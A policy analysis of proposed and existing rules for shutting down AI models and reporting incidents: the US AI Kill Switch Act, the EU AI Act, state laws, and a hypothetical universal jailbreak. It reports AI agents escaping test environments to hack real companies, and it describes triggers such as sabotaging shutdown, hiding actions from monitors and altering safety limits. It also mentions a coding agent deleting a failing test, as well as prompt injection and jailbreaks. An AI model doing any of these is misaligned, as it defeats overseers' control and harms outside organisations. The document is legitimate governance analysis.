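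By early July, Anthropic had published its draft severity scale and opened a HackerOne channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks, the commitments that outsiders can check most easily. Outsiders can't tell whether it has notified officials of jailbreaks as promised, because those notices are private. Anthropic could help them judge by publishing how many notices it sends each quarter and how soon after each report it sends them, without describing the jailbreaks.

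Anthropic's conduct in a different kind of incident was mixed. On 30 July, it disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of test environments and compromised real organisations. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the company found them in an internal review begun after a similar incident at OpenAI. The victims had not noticed, so Anthropic could have kept quiet for longer, but one of them had still not heard from the company when it published the disclosure. The incidents were malfunctions, not misuse, so the June promises may not have covered them. It is also unclear whether officials heard before the public did.

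*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. This didn't break Anthropic's June commitments, including the promise of early access, because Anthropic made them to the US government. But the institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and its experts had found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models within hours. By leaving it out, Anthropic lost one of the testers most likely to find a serious jailbreak before the public could use the model.

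## Who can order a shutdown, and what must be reported?

In the European Union, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. The United States has no federal law written for that purpose, so the government relied on export controls in June 2026. A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order shutdowns. Three US states have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, but developers don't normally have to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody under any of these laws.

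### Three separate powers

A law can require developers to have a working kill switch, let officials order developers to use it, or require developers to report incidents. It can do any of these without the others.

| Rule | Must developers have a switch? | Can officials order a shutdown? | Must developers report incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Yes | Yes, after a covered incident | Yes |
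| EU AI Act | Not expressly | Yes, by having a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | No | Yes |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | No | No |

### Who would the AI Kill Switch Act cover?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others, for instance through an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

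The bill also covers companies that run products built on someone else's model, if they earn enough from doing so. A cloud provider that sells access to Claude could therefore need its own kill switch. This would help in an emergency, because a developer's switch may not work on its partners' servers.

The revenue test could leave out new models if it applies to each model separately. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and the bill would not have covered it in the weeks after its release, when outsiders had tested it least. This gap does not exist if the test adds up everything a company earns from its large models. The wording allows either reading, but DHS could settle the matter when it revises the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

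### What would developers have to be able to do?

DHS would also have 90 days to make a rule requiring a developer to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The bill only requires DHS to consider throttling, or slowing a system down, when it writes the rule, though the sponsors also describe it as a requirement. DHS must also consider disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model. These steps resemble those O'Brien et al. proposed in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections". If DHS left them out, a developer could comply even if it couldn't turn off one dangerous function, such as code execution, while keeping the rest of the system running.

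The timetable is also awkward because DHS would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, a deadline three months after the binding rule is due.

### What would trigger an order?

The homeland security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would act through the head of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

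- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters.

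Only the second kind requires harm. None of them counts if it happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's weaknesses) or other structured testing. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, so without this exclusion a developer would have to report its own successful tests.

But the exclusion may apply to one of the incidents the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

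DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had left by the time it reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applies. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

The sponsors' other example, Fable 5, fits no better. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which looks like structured testing, and their report described no harm. DHS might have lacked the power to act in either case.

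### Would a person's misuse count?

The definitions cover a system escaping control more clearly than a person misusing one. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, has it write ransomware, and releases the ransomware himself, causing $300 million of damage. The developer did not intend the model to write ransomware, so this might count as the second kind of incident. But the damage has to result from the system's own conduct, and the developer would argue that the criminal caused it. That argument would be much weaker if a jailbroken agent had broken into the victims' networks itself.

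The definition of loss of control is broader. A jailbroken model pursues its user's goal, which the developer did not intend, so every successful jailbreak outside a test would be a covered incident under this reading, even one that only makes a chatbot swear. The sponsors probably did not mean this, since their examples concern systems that disobey their developer or operator. Prompt injection fits those examples better. If planted text makes a power company's agent ignore its instructions, the agent is acting against its operator in the kind of setting the bill mentions.

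Only the requirement to be able to suspend accounts clearly addresses misuse. It covers any account that the developer or DHS identifies as likely to break the law or the terms of service. However, the bill requires developers only to have this ability, and DHS could not issue an emergency order to use it until a covered incident had occurred. Unless the damage was already very large, an order against misuse would depend on a contested reading of the bill.

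### Orders, penalties and review

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could require anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

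Most violations of the bill would carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. For violations of the emergency provisions, including disobeying a shutdown order, the maximum would be $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. DHS would have to give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty.

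A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order. DHS would then have five days to decide, and if it didn't respond, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken order could keep a company offline for a week before DHS's deadline passed. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

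Neither chamber has passed the bill. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The EU's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

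The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk before any deaths or loss of control occur, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a "systemic risk", meaning one that could spread widely because of what the most capable models can do. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include intentional misuse among these risks. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would therefore be a much clearer case for the Commission to act on than for DHS under the US bill.

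The Commission would probably act more slowly, however. It may have to request information and carry out an evaluation first, and it can open a formal dialogue with the developer before it asks for any measures. The procedure is better suited to dealing with a developer that neglects a risk for months than to stopping an attack that lasts only hours.

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models adds deadlines for an initial report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach,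 ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

### Reporting deadlines in three states

California, New York and Illinois require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate (2026) text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, and California's definition is very similar. Theft or alteration of model parameters, or loss of control of a model, counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside tests designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

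| Law | Ordinary deadline | When the clock starts | If death or serious injury is imminent | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | 24 hours | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | When the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 |

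The ordinary report goes to a state office, and the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable authority.

Under these laws, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon qualifies, so the laws cover some misuse. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal uses ransomware that a model wrote but directs the attack himself, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, even if the damage reaches $2 billion. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 approved each main stage of their attacks, so their campaign might have fallen outside the definition however much harm it caused.

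The penalties are much smaller than those in the federal bill. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states limit these fines to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer must report but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

The public will learn little from the reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that Californians cannot obtain them through records requests, and that copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. New York and Illinois also exempt reports from their public records laws. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029. New York and Illinois will anonymise and combine the incidents, so customers will not know which developers had them.

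A federal law could simplify reporting or add to it. New York and Illinois let a developer meet their reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report, much longer than the states' 72 hours, so they would probably have to report under both federal and state rules. Moran's separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would also require reports to the commerce secretary.

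Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast had not seen bill text matching that outline.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, coordinate scanning so that organisations do not interfere with each other, prioritise repairs, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

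The order gives the clearinghouse no role in repairing jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model found a critical hole in a mail server, for example, the clearinghouse could help the server's maker patch the hole, but the AI developer would still be responsible for fixing the model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would instead collect jailbreaks and pass them to the affected developers.

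The order also provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The section on that scheme rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 under export law.

### One jailbreak under all the rules

Suppose in September 2027 a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that gets a leading hosted model to give expert help with a biological weapon. She has told nobody else, and the developer's logs contain no sign that anyone has used the jailbreak. The model and the company are large enough to fall under every law above, and Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act unchanged.

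The flaw is severe, but none of the incident-reporting rules clearly applies. Nobody has been hurt, so it is not a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in the three states. The model also did not try to deceive its developer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the researcher's work probably counts as structured testing, so the developer would not have to report it and DHS could not order a shutdown.

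Other duties would still apply. New York requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if this developer had promised to contain universal jailbreaks within a day, it could be fined for missing that deadline. New York and Illinois also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it would be risky to keep advertising that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In the EU, the developer must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the Commission could decide to evaluate the model. If the developer were Anthropic, its promise to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks would also apply.

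The researcher could contact New York or Illinois herself, because both states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. But officials there only have to review reports from developers, and they could set hers aside because no harm has occurred.

Now suppose the developer learns that an attacker has already used the technique in Milan, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 45. These 57 casualties exceed the states' threshold of 50. The developer would have 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report to California. If more people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to warn a suitable authority. It would also have to report to the AI Office, within ten days if it had signed the Code of Practice. The 12 deaths exceed the US bill's threshold of 10, so DHS could consider an order, although the developer might argue that the attacker, not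 the model, caused them.

An official could do much more to prevent deaths with the first report than with the second. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a confidential report of any confirmed universal jailbreak for mass-casualty weapons, whether or not anyone has used it. This requirement would produce few reports because such jailbreaks are rare. Each report should describe the jailbreak's severity and the progress of the fix, but not the technique.

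### Should officials have the power?

The best argument for a statute is how the government had to act against Fable 5 without one. The Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Export law divides users by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak is dangerous. An order under the bill could be limited to one account or one function, and DHS would have to explain it to Congress.

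An official could also order a shutdown that a developer might delay to avoid losing revenue. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that dependable controls would help developers win customers. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build switches, and the law is needed mainly for those that don't build them. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Those voters supported having a switch, but they may feel differently about who should control it.

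Officials can make mistakes, and a mistaken shutdown would harm many people. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government takes offline. The bill requires DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders. Supporters can answer that a proportionate order would have to take hospitals and power companies into account. An expiry date would be a better protection. For example, an order could lapse after seven days unless technical experts outside DHS had confirmed the danger. A week should often be long enough, judging by how quickly Anthropic compared models in June.

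Political pressure is harder to guard against. The president can dismiss the homeland security secretary, and the administration distrusted Anthropic before it restricted Fable 5. A president could use the same power against a company that had criticised him. The government already has export controls, and supporters can argue that the bill at least adds an appeal and court review. But the bill leaves export controls in place, so officials could still choose whichever law was easier to satisfy. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to shut down a model used by Americans.

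Officials might also protect a company they favour. The bill requires a report to Congress only when DHS issues an order, so a decision not to issue one could leave no public record.

The last objection is that the triggers are too vague. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. If developers reported every such event, DHS would receive thousands of trivial reports, and a secretary looking for an excuse to act could find one at almost any company. But requiring serious harm in every case would be worse, because a model that hides its actions from its monitors is dangerous before anyone gets hurt.

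A better solution would be to keep a low threshold for reports and set a higher one for shutdown orders. A developer might have to report any case in which a model disabled its monitoring, but DHS could order a shutdown only if serious harm was likely and the developer had failed to contain it. Congress would have to make this change because the bill's text fixes the definition of a covered incident and lets CISA revise only which companies and systems are covered, although Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers.
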